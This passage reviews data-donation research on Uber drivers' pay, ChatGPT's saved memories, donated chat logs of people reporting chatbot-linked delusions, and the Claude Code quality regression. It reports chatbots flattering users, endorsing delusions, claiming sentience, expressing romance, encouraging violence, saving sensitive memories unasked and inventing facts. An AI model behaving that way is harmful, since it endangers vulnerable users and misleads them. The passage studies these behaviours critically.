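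Their claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted drivers' pay in another year. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average every time. They concluded that drivers' accumulated knowledge had lost its value. But a model trained on 2019 trips explained 83 per cent of the variation in 2024 pay, nearly as much as one trained on 2023 trips. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. The changes to Uber's data in 2022 may account for some of the failures.

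### FairFare

US drivers have no general right of access to their data like the GDPR's, so FairFare gets their records another way. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (*FairFare*, 2025) built the tool with a Colorado union that wanted evidence for a bill on rideshare pay. They first considered asking passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because a passenger's complaint could get a driver removed from the app.

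In the version the researchers built, a driver opens a website, agrees to take part and logs in to Uber through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records with the worker's permission. Argyle then copies the driver's past trips and adds new ones daily. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber while another ordered rides, and the amounts in the data matched what both had seen in the app. Drivers answer a short survey before they see Uber's average, highest and lowest share of their own fares.

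The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, including tips, and Uber kept an average of 30 per cent of each fare. Its share peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24 per cent in 2024. By late November 2024, after publicity from a media organisation, more than 500 drivers across the US had donated data on over 800,000 rides.

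The 30 per cent figure isn't comparable with the British one because Calacci and colleagues removed all rides on which Uber lost money, whereas Binns and colleagues kept them. If Uber lost 20 per cent of the fare on a tenth of rides and kept 30 per cent on the others, its average share would be 25 per cent, but researchers who removed the loss-making rides would report 30. Both figures, however, are averages of percentages. Dividing average fees by average fares without tips gives about 34 per cent, which suggests that Uber kept a larger share of expensive fares in Colorado too.

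The drivers surveyed thought a fair share for Uber was 21 per cent and guessed that it was taking 55 per cent. The pooled records showed that Uber actually took 33 per cent from this group, which was more than they thought fair but far less than they had guessed.

#### From figures to a law

Colorado passed the bill, SB 24-75, in June 2024. Since February 2025, rideshare companies have had to show both driver and passenger, after each trip, how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Drivers can now calculate the company's share. The law doesn't limit that share or set minimum pay.

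It is hard to tell how much FairFare contributed. Two of the union's organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the figures helped them decide what to demand and made their case more credible. They blamed the failure of a similar bill the year before partly on the companies having data when the union did not. But the researchers can't trace any wording in the law to their figures. They also warn that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union.

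### What workers want from sharing

Organisers want totals they can show to lawmakers, but workers often want help with their own decisions. When Binns and colleagues showed early charts to 15 drivers, some said seeing a downward trend in pay would help them decide whether to leave Uber. Others wanted to know when and where to work.

In a study published in 2025, Jane Hsieh and colleagues tested Gig2Gether, a website for sharing figures and stories about gig work. The test lasted seven days and involved 16 workers from three platforms in different lines of work. The workers used the site to support each other and to plan their finances. They suggested it could also help them test their theories about the platforms' algorithms together and inform policy on safety and pay. The trial could show what appealed to these workers, but it was too short to show whether they would keep entering data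 for months. Workers may be more likely to use a tool long enough to reveal a slow fall in pay if it is useful to each of them straight away.

### The same method applied to ChatGPT

Data exports can also show what a chatbot has recorded about its users. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a person, such as their job or plans, and uses them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these notes in exports from 80 of the people who donated their data to *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

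The researchers reconstructed the memories from the conversation file. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the file records both the note and a confirmation. They searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the user's preceding message, finding 2,050 memory entries from 65 people.

Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message in which the user had asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked. A keyword search can miss requests in unexpected words, and nearly half of the 65 people mainly used languages other than English. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a search that covered several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes, and still found that only 4.6 per cent of entries followed a request. They studied 7,051 entries from 766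 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

OpenAI's stated policy allowed ChatGPT to save details useful for future conversations without being asked. But OpenAI also said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless asked. Dash and colleagues classified 7 per cent of entries as containing data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, and found health information in ChatGPT's saved memories for 35 per cent of participants.

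These figures are less certain than the count of requests, because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the entries. On a sample of 100 entries, two researchers agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time about which ones contained personal or sensitive data, but with the model only 74 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless entries as sensitive, about two-fifths of its flags would be mistakes. Zaman and Hoque's classifier had a similar problem. It labelled 41 per cent of entries as health disclosures but scored 82 per cent as containing no personal health data, so more than a fifth of entries received contradictory labels.

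Most of the memories were accurate. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each one with the user's history. It classified 77 per cent as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent as having little or no support. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. That mistake is trivial, but a wrong note about someone's health could affect the advice they get for months. To detect such harm, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without the note, which an export does not allow.

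Researchers may no longer be able to repeat the study. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of memories with a summary by default, and that exports no longer seemed to include the entries. People in the EU and UK could still formally request them, because Article 15 covers personal data whether or not the company's download tool includes it. But getting hundreds of donors to make formal requests is much harder than getting them to use the download tool.

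### Who controls the pooled records

Drivers who join FairFare can have their data deleted at any time, but the researchers decide who gets access to the pooled records. In a data cooperative, the contributors make that decision because they run the cooperative as its members.

Members of a data cooperative usually have one vote each, however much data they contribute. They elect a board and can set rules, for example that universities may use the data free of charge but companies must pay. The cooperative then grants licences, each of which lets a particular user analyse certain data for a stated purpose and period. A majority vote can't remove an individual member's rights. If the cooperative relies on members' consent to share their data, the GDPR lets any member withdraw that consent, however the others voted.

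MIDATA, a health cooperative founded in Switzerland in 2015, let people store copies of their health data and decide study by study whether to share it. Non-members could do this too, but only members could vote. Salus, a health cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, wrote a standard licence for its members' data. The licence allows only non-commercial health research, requires researchers to share their results free of charge, and lets members withdraw.

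People sometimes confuse data cooperatives with data trusts and research archives, which also hold data from many people.

| | Who decides on uses | Whose interests come first | What a dissatisfied contributor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, through votes and an elected board | The members as a group | Vote, stand for the board or leave |
| Data trust | Trustees, within the terms of the trust | The beneficiaries named in the trust | Take the trustees to court |
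| Research archive | The archive and the researchers who deposited the data | Research, within the terms of donors' consent | Withdraw, if the data can still be traced to them |

Trustees have a legal duty to put the beneficiaries' interests before their own, whereas the directors of a cooperative normally owe their duties to the organisation as a whole. A trust may therefore suit people who want protection but don't have time to attend meetings, while a cooperative may suit people who want a say.

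#### Money and membership

A cooperative has to pay for secure storage, legal advice and people who can repair the data when a company changes its files. If 2,000 drivers each paid £2 a month, it would have £48,000 a year, roughly enough for one data specialist. Recruiting that many would be hard, since Worker Info Exchange's study had 258 drivers and the Colorado union recruited 45. Charitable foundations supported Worker Info Exchange, and a grant helped to start FairFare, but grants can run out before a cooperative has the years of records needed to detect a gradual change in pay.

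The alternative is to sell access to the data. The Good Data, a British cooperative that has since dissolved, sold its members' browsing data and put part of the proceeds into small loans for people in poorer countries. Driver's Seat, a US cooperative of gig drivers, set out to sell analyses of its members' data to city agencies and share the profits with the drivers.

Selling data can conflict with using it to expose harm. A buyer may pay more for exclusive access, but other researchers can't check a finding if the data behind it is secret. The richest customers may include the company under investigation or its competitors. A cooperative that depends on such a customer has a reason to avoid questions that could embarrass that customer.

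Even if a cooperative has no customers, its members may not want every result published. Calacci and colleagues found that averages were less useful to the organisers than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more. When the figures did not support their arguments, the organisers looked for other data that did. Members can also disagree. If the 114 long-serving British drivers had formed a cooperative, most would have had reason to campaign against dynamic pricing, but 21 were earning more per hour than before.

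## Chatbot transcripts and testimony from people who report harm

To find out how a chatbot contributed to someone's mental breakdown, researchers have to look at what it wrote. Some people who believe a chatbot harmed them have donated their chat histories for this purpose. Others, or their relatives, have answered a questionnaire about what happened. All of them came forward because something had gone wrong, so their records can show how such crises develop but not how common they are.

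### The Human Line Project

Much of this material comes through one support group. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, launched the Human Line Project while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown, as Patriquin reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Michigan Public (2026) put the group's membership at around 200 in January 2026. Some members had been through a crisis themselves, and others were friends or relatives of someone who had. Brisson told AFP that most members had been using ChatGPT, according to Daily Sabah. ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its rivals, so this doesn't show that it is more dangerous.

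### Nineteen chat histories

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited volunteers through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. The Human Line Project passed on more logs, with the owners' consent, after removing identifying details. Journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated.

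The researchers excluded non-English logs, files that were hard to process and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The last exclusion guaranteed that all 19 remaining logs would contain delusional talk, so its presence in every log is not a finding.

Two participants' logs contained 48 per cent of the messages. To stop them dominating the results, the researchers calculated most rates for each participant separately and then averaged them. This makes a big difference for some behaviours. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22 per cent of all their messages, but the average across participants was 9 per cent.

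#### Labelling the messages

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and listed 28 kinds of message, which they called codes. Some codes describe the user, such as expressing isolation or treating the chatbot as a person, and others describe the chatbot, such as dismissing evidence against the user's theory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, using the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a message counted as a match if it scored at least 7, but the codes for self-harm, violence and a few others required a 9.

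To check the labels, three people rated each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. The model agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. Agreement among the human raters was slightly higher, at 0.61 on a similar scale.

Nearly all the model's mistakes were false positives. In the randomly sampled half of the 560 messages, the model flagged 49 messages and the human majority flagged 25. Accuracy also varied a lot between codes.

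| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged across participants | Flags in the sample that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
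| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance are therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be several times too high. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and human reviewers confirmed 8 of the 12 flags for that code.

Moore and colleagues conclude that sycophancy "saturates" these conversations. They found it in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages according to the paper's results section, and more than 80 per cent according to its introduction. But they count ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user has just said as sycophancy. Chatbots may do these things just as often in harmless conversations, which the study did not examine.

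### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because messages about suicide and violence are so sensitive, two researchers read every user message the model had flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. This review could not find messages the model had missed, such as any that used euphemisms for suicide.

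The researchers then looked at how the chatbots responded.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage in the paper gives 17 per cent as the rate at which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence, but this is almost certainly the rate at which they discouraged it. The paper's introduction gives the rate of encouraging or facilitating violence as a third, and its chart shows 33.3 per cent for encouraging violence and 16.7 per cent for discouraging it. The online summary that Moore and colleagues later published repeats the chart's figures.

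Even the corrected figure is uncertain. It corresponds to about 28 of the 82 violent messages, and the researchers checked those 82 by hand but relied on the model's labels for the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for facilitating violence and 3 of 10 for discouraging it. The true number could therefore be well below 28, although the 30 per cent confirmation rate can't be applied directly, because a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just made a threat. The rate also depends heavily on a few people, since only two participants sent five or more violent messages.

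A single exchange can prove that a chatbot's safeguards can fail, whatever the overall failure rate. One user threatened to kill staff at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, seek it with her beside him.

### How the conversations developed

The full logs show changes that no single message would reveal. One participant was writing a screenplay, became attached to a character and asked the chatbot to play it. The participant developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it wrote love letters. Another participant was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation. This participant came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. The log shows where that belief came from, but the participant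 might have developed another delusion without the chatbot.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression in interviews with nine people who said they had experienced such spirals. Participants often described starting with practical tasks and moving on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on grand theories. Some lost sleep or money. The interviews do not independently confirm the findings of Moore and colleagues, who say that many of the people in their study also took part in the interviews.

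Moore and colleagues also looked for patterns in the order of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages as it was on average. That average covers all 19 people, including those who never expressed romantic interest, so the ratio partly reflects the difference between users who had romantic conversations and users who did not. Comparing each person's romantic messages with the same person's other messages would give a fairer figure.

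Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. They acknowledge that romance may have kept people talking, or that people who talked for hours may have been more likely to become romantic.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether users and chatbots reinforced each other's delusions. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. A feedback loop would produce this result, but so could a change of topic that affected both sides. Gemini also labelled each message with the previous three in view, so it may have given neighbouring messages labels that were too similar.

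### Replaying the conversations to other models

Donated logs also let researchers run experiments on chatbots without exposing anyone to harm. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long, from 18 people's logs. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They did not add the reply to the conversation, so every model received the same history.

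The original replies, about two-thirds of them written by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86.2 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3 per cent. The researchers had expected a drop because they had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so choosing the worst ones makes a model's usual behaviour look worse than it is, even in the same conversation. The new replies also lacked any hidden instructions or memories that ChatGPT had used at the time.

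GPT-5.4, a later model, showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of its replies. But newer models were not better in every respect, and every model tested showed some delusional behaviour.

The length of the conversation also mattered. When the researchers put another 350 earlier messages in front of an excerpt, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Only excerpts from deep inside long conversations had that many earlier messages, so part of the rise may come from differences between excerpts. Still, this is better evidence of cause than the logs alone, because the researchers controlled how much history the model received. The test covers only the chatbot's behaviour, since no user read the new replies.

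### The 185 accounts

Far more people will fill in a form than hand over their chat history. The Human Line Project collected accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026, and gave them to researchers at King's College London after removing identifying details. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) screened 237 responses and removed duplicates, empty responses and ones with too little detail. That left 185 responses, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to them.

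The form for relatives and friends asked for the person's age and country, the chatbot they used and when the harm happened. It asked whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, whether they had withdrawn from other people, and how their behaviour had changed. It also listed harms to tick, including hospitalisation, psychosis, job loss, divorce and death.

Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The first two raters agreed about delusions 71 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. Short accounts often did not reveal how firmly someone had held a belief.

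Across all the accounts, 39 people had been admitted to hospital, 31 had lost a job and 61 had seen a relationship break down. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Users' accounts were quite different from those of people close to them.

| Coded as present | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
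| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives reported more changes in the user, while users reported more about what the chatbot had done. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, and that relatives may write in about more severe cases. The similar rates of hospital admission are some evidence against the second explanation. The questions probably contributed to the difference too, since the form for relatives and friends asked directly about isolation.

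For the same reason, the overall figures can mislead. The paper reports previous mental illness in 32 per cent of accounts, but only the users' form asked about past diagnoses. The figure among users was 55 per cent.

#### A peak in mid-2025

Most of the 86 accounts with a usable date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, but they add that growing use of chatbots could also explain the peak. The timing of the form could explain it too, because the form opened in August 2025 and people are more likely to report something recent. A form that opened in August 2024 might have produced a peak in mid-2024.

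#### Declared interests

Two authors, Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, declare funding from OpenAI for other mental health research and state that the company had no role in this study. Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, is also an author but declares no payment for that position. The project received no fee for the data, and the King's College London team did the coding and analysis independently. If the OpenAI funding and Brisson's position biased the study at all, they would do so in opposite directions. Outsiders can apply for the coded data, but they can't easily check the coding because the original accounts remain private.

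The accounts and the 19 logs are also not fully separate evidence, because both studies drew on the Human Line Project. With identifying details removed, it is hard to tell whether the same person appears in both.

### Donated chats with AI companions

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for ongoing personal relationships. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) could use only 145 of the 553 transcripts that users of these two services had donated. They removed conversations that were too short and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

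The filter makes sense for a study of how chatbots respond to real distress, since a character's grief in a story is not the user's. But it could remove the early stages of a harm that begins in fiction, as the screenwriter's did in Moore and colleagues' study. The transcripts also omitted the settings that users had chosen for their characters, so a cold reply might reflect the user's instructions.

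Chu and colleagues added 386 conversations from a separate study, in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they expressed and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to offer practical help than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which tended to ask questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

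The comparison between services is weak, because the GPT-4.1 users were in an organised study and the others chose which of their chats to donate. The change over four weeks is more convincing, since it concerns one chatbot in one study. The researchers also warn that their classifier missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. A low count therefore doesn't prove that such replies were rare.

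### Conversations from people not chosen for harm

To judge whether the behaviour in harmed people's logs is unusual, researchers need ordinary conversations to compare it with. Two large public collections could provide some. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a sharing link. The researchers found the links through the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

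Moore and colleagues have published their labelling tool, so others could run it on these collections. If chatbots also praised users in 65 per cent of WildChat messages, the rate in the 19 logs would not be unusual. If chatbots claimed to be sentient in 1 per cent of ordinary messages but 21 per cent of those in the logs, the difference would need explaining. A fair comparison would have to match conversations by model, date, topic and length.

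Conversation length would be the hardest to match. ShareChat conversations average 4.6 turns, whereas the longest conversation in the 19 logs has 5,067 messages. Most of ShareChat also lacks an identifier linking conversations by the same user, so that part of the data can't show someone's beliefs changing over months.

Neither WildChat nor ShareChat is a random sample. WildChat's users knew that others would read their chats, which may have discouraged private disclosures. ShareChat contains only what people chose to publish. That could include delusions, since some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had publicised work they did with a chatbot during a spiral. Neither collection records whether users came to harm, so researchers would not know which conversations belonged in a healthy comparison group.

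General collections are more useful as a source of realistic tests. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three language models in turn to search 3.2 million WildChat prompts for English small talk in which ChatGPT's first reply broke a set of rules, such as those against flattering users or posing as a replacement for human company. The search found 1,047 candidates, and the researchers kept 322 after removing duplicates and unsuitable messages. They then added 647 rewritten prompts and tested 26 models. Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8 per cent of checks.

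The search covered only small talk in English, and nobody knows how many violations the first and weakest of the three models discarded, so dividing 1,047 by 3.2 million doesn't show that such replies are extremely rare. The 13.8 per cent isn't an everyday rate either, because the researchers chose and rewrote prompts to provoke violations.

### Inference without a comparison group

The 19 logs and 185 accounts show how delusions can develop during heavy chatbot use. They give a minimum number of people affected but not a rate. Companies know how many users they have and have published their own estimates based on users' conversations.

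Cases alone can't show whether a feature they share is a risk factor. In 18 of the 19 logs, or 95 per cent, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. If the same share holds among all heavy users who develop a serious delusion, such claims are associated with a higher risk only if fewer than 95 per cent of unaffected heavy users encounter them.

| Unaffected heavy users whose chatbot made such claims | Risk with such claims, per 10,000 users | Risk without them, per 10,000 users | Ratio |
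|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 0.07 | 44 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The same 19 logs are compatible with every row. The 95 per cent figure partly results from how the researchers selected the logs, since claims of sentience were among the signs of delusion they looked for. Even in the first row, more than 99.9 per cent of the people whose chatbot claimed to be sentient would be unaffected.

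A ratio of 44 would not establish cause either. Someone who is already becoming unwell may ask a chatbot whether it is alive, and a sycophantic chatbot may say yes. The chatbot's claim would then result from the delusion, though it might still make the delusion worse.

Comparing each person with themselves would help, as it did in the study of rofecoxib. Several of the 19 logs cover more than 500 days, so researchers could compare the chatbot's messages in the weeks before someone's beliefs changed with its messages in earlier months. This would control for lasting differences between people, such as a history of mental illness. But if an illness was already developing for another reason, it could have changed what the person wrote, and so what the chatbot replied, before anyone noticed the delusion. To see which came first, researchers would need to follow heavy users from before any symptoms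 appeared. If 1 in 10,000 develops a serious delusion during the study, they would need about 30,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

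## User complaints, session logs and crowd tests of AI models

A donated transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, but not whether it would have written the same thing a month earlier. Companies often change a model, or the software around it, while people are using it. A single user will struggle to notice these changes, because answers vary from one attempt to the next and people rarely repeat the same task from week to week.

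### Complaints about Claude Code

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes software by editing a developer's files and running commands, sometimes for half an hour without help. By January 2026, the website MarginLab was testing it daily for signs of decline. In a discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, copied at frontpage, one reader pointed to a fall of about 4 per cent over a month. A co-author of SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, objected that MarginLab seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

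The objection is easy to check. If Claude Code passes about half its tasks, a run of 50 tasks has a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points from chance alone. Running 300 tasks five times a day would cut the margin to about 2.5 points.

Complaints multiplied over the next two months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many developers and heavy users thought Claude was ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. Some suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the product to save money, which the company denied.

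Such complaints are hard to interpret because people complain about AI products all the time. In the discussion at frontpage, a developer of a different product wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse. Several times, the developer had announced an improvement too early, and users had praised it before it reached them.

### What 6,852 session files showed

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a much more detailed complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. The complaint, issue 42796, drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

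Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. The complaint was based on 6,852 of these logs, which cover 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) between 30 January and 1 April. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted a version of it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Vanik described the data as his own, and Claude wrote the text.

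| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude was increasingly changing code without looking at it first. It also seemed to be reasoning less. The median length of the reasoning, or "thinking", that it writes out before acting fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by late February.

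In early March, Claude Code began hiding the model's thinking from users. Vanik could still estimate the length of the thinking because longer passages carry longer coded signatures. According to the analysis, the hiding "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality.

### Anthropic's explanation

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that hiding the thinking affected only the display, but that two other changes could have reduced the thinking itself. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort setting. Users could reverse both changes. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

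On 23 April the company published a fuller account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sessions on the default setting |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
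| Hidden instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Sessions with any of three recent models |

The bug came from an attempt to save time. When someone returned to an idle session, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and to users it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

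### Comparing the logs with the explanation

Three weeks before Anthropic published its account, the logs correctly showed that Claude Code's behaviour had changed. But most of the change happened before any of the three causes Anthropic named. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, while the effort setting did not change until March. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the bug and none of the period when the model was instructed to be brief.

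Vanik's own figures are also evidence against the idea that hiding the thinking caused the fall in its estimated length. The estimate was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the hiding was complete. Cherny suggested that the missing text had misled the analysis, but that can't explain the fall in February, when all the thinking was still visible.

Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. In another reply, Cherny discussed five transcripts from a user who had kept effort on high. Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, on turns where it did no reasoning, and had answered correctly on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement and another saw none. Anthropic's account of 23 April does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, and its effect can't be separated in the logs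 from that of a new model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released at about the same time.

Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. He had lost most of his January logs, so the "good" period is short. Based on the percentages in the analysis, it contains about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March.

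Several of the more dramatic figures do not hold up:

- A script that stopped Claude from giving up early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to the decline, so it may not have been running earlier.
- API requests (calls to Anthropic's servers) supposedly rose 80-fold from February to March. The February figure is 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, which can't be complete, since a prompt normally needs at least one request.
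- The analysis inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high, because the gap between the best and worst hours of the day had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. Without the two hours that had 50 or fewer passages of thinking, the later figure is also 2.6.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic tested the lower effort setting and found slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but it misjudged which mattered more to users. Its checks missed the other two faults.

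The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking made it even harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but for some users they are normal. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

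Weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to be brief. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a drop of 3 per cent. Outsiders would have had little chance of measuring that drop, because detecting a fall from 50 to 47 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 4,400 test results before the change and as many after it. At 50 tasks a day, collecting them would take 87 days on each side of the change, but the instruction was in use for only four days.

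Anthropic's engineers began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The company said that users who sent reports from inside the program, or posted examples that others could reproduce, allowed it to find the faults.

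The complaints came from many users, so the problem was unlikely to lie in one person's projects, but they gave little indication of when it began. The logs dated the change to within a week or two, but they came from one team and apparently from one developer. If a hundred teams had run the same analysis, they could have separated the causes by comparing users. Users who had always set effort to high should have noticed no change on 4 March, and those who never left a session idle should not have been affected by the bug.

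Anthropic's account may also be incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes a separate complaint from Reddit users that Claude Code was handing tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs revealed it. One user warned that in automated work, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Why GPT-4o's flattery was easier to catch

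OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 after about a week, whereas complaints about Claude Code went on for more than a month before Anthropic explained them. This was mostly because the GPT-4o fault was easier to recognize and confirm. Anyone who read a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea could see what was wrong without knowing its earlier answers. Nearly every user had the update at the same time, so others could try a similar prompt and post their results.

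Many users tested ChatGPT for fun. Dai and colleagues describe some who reported worse answers to mathematical questions and others who invented absurd or alarming prompts to see what ChatGPT would endorse. The researchers compare this to informal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It quickly produced vivid examples, but they did not represent ordinary use.

Social media is a crude way of pooling reports. Readers notice when many people describe the same problem, and companies notice when the posts spread. But whether a post spreads depends on how striking it is and how many people recognise the problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 affected users posts about a fault. A fault that affects 100 million people would produce 10,000 posts, while one that affects only 20,000 people who use the chatbot with a screen reader would produce two, and the two users who posted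 may never see each other's posts.

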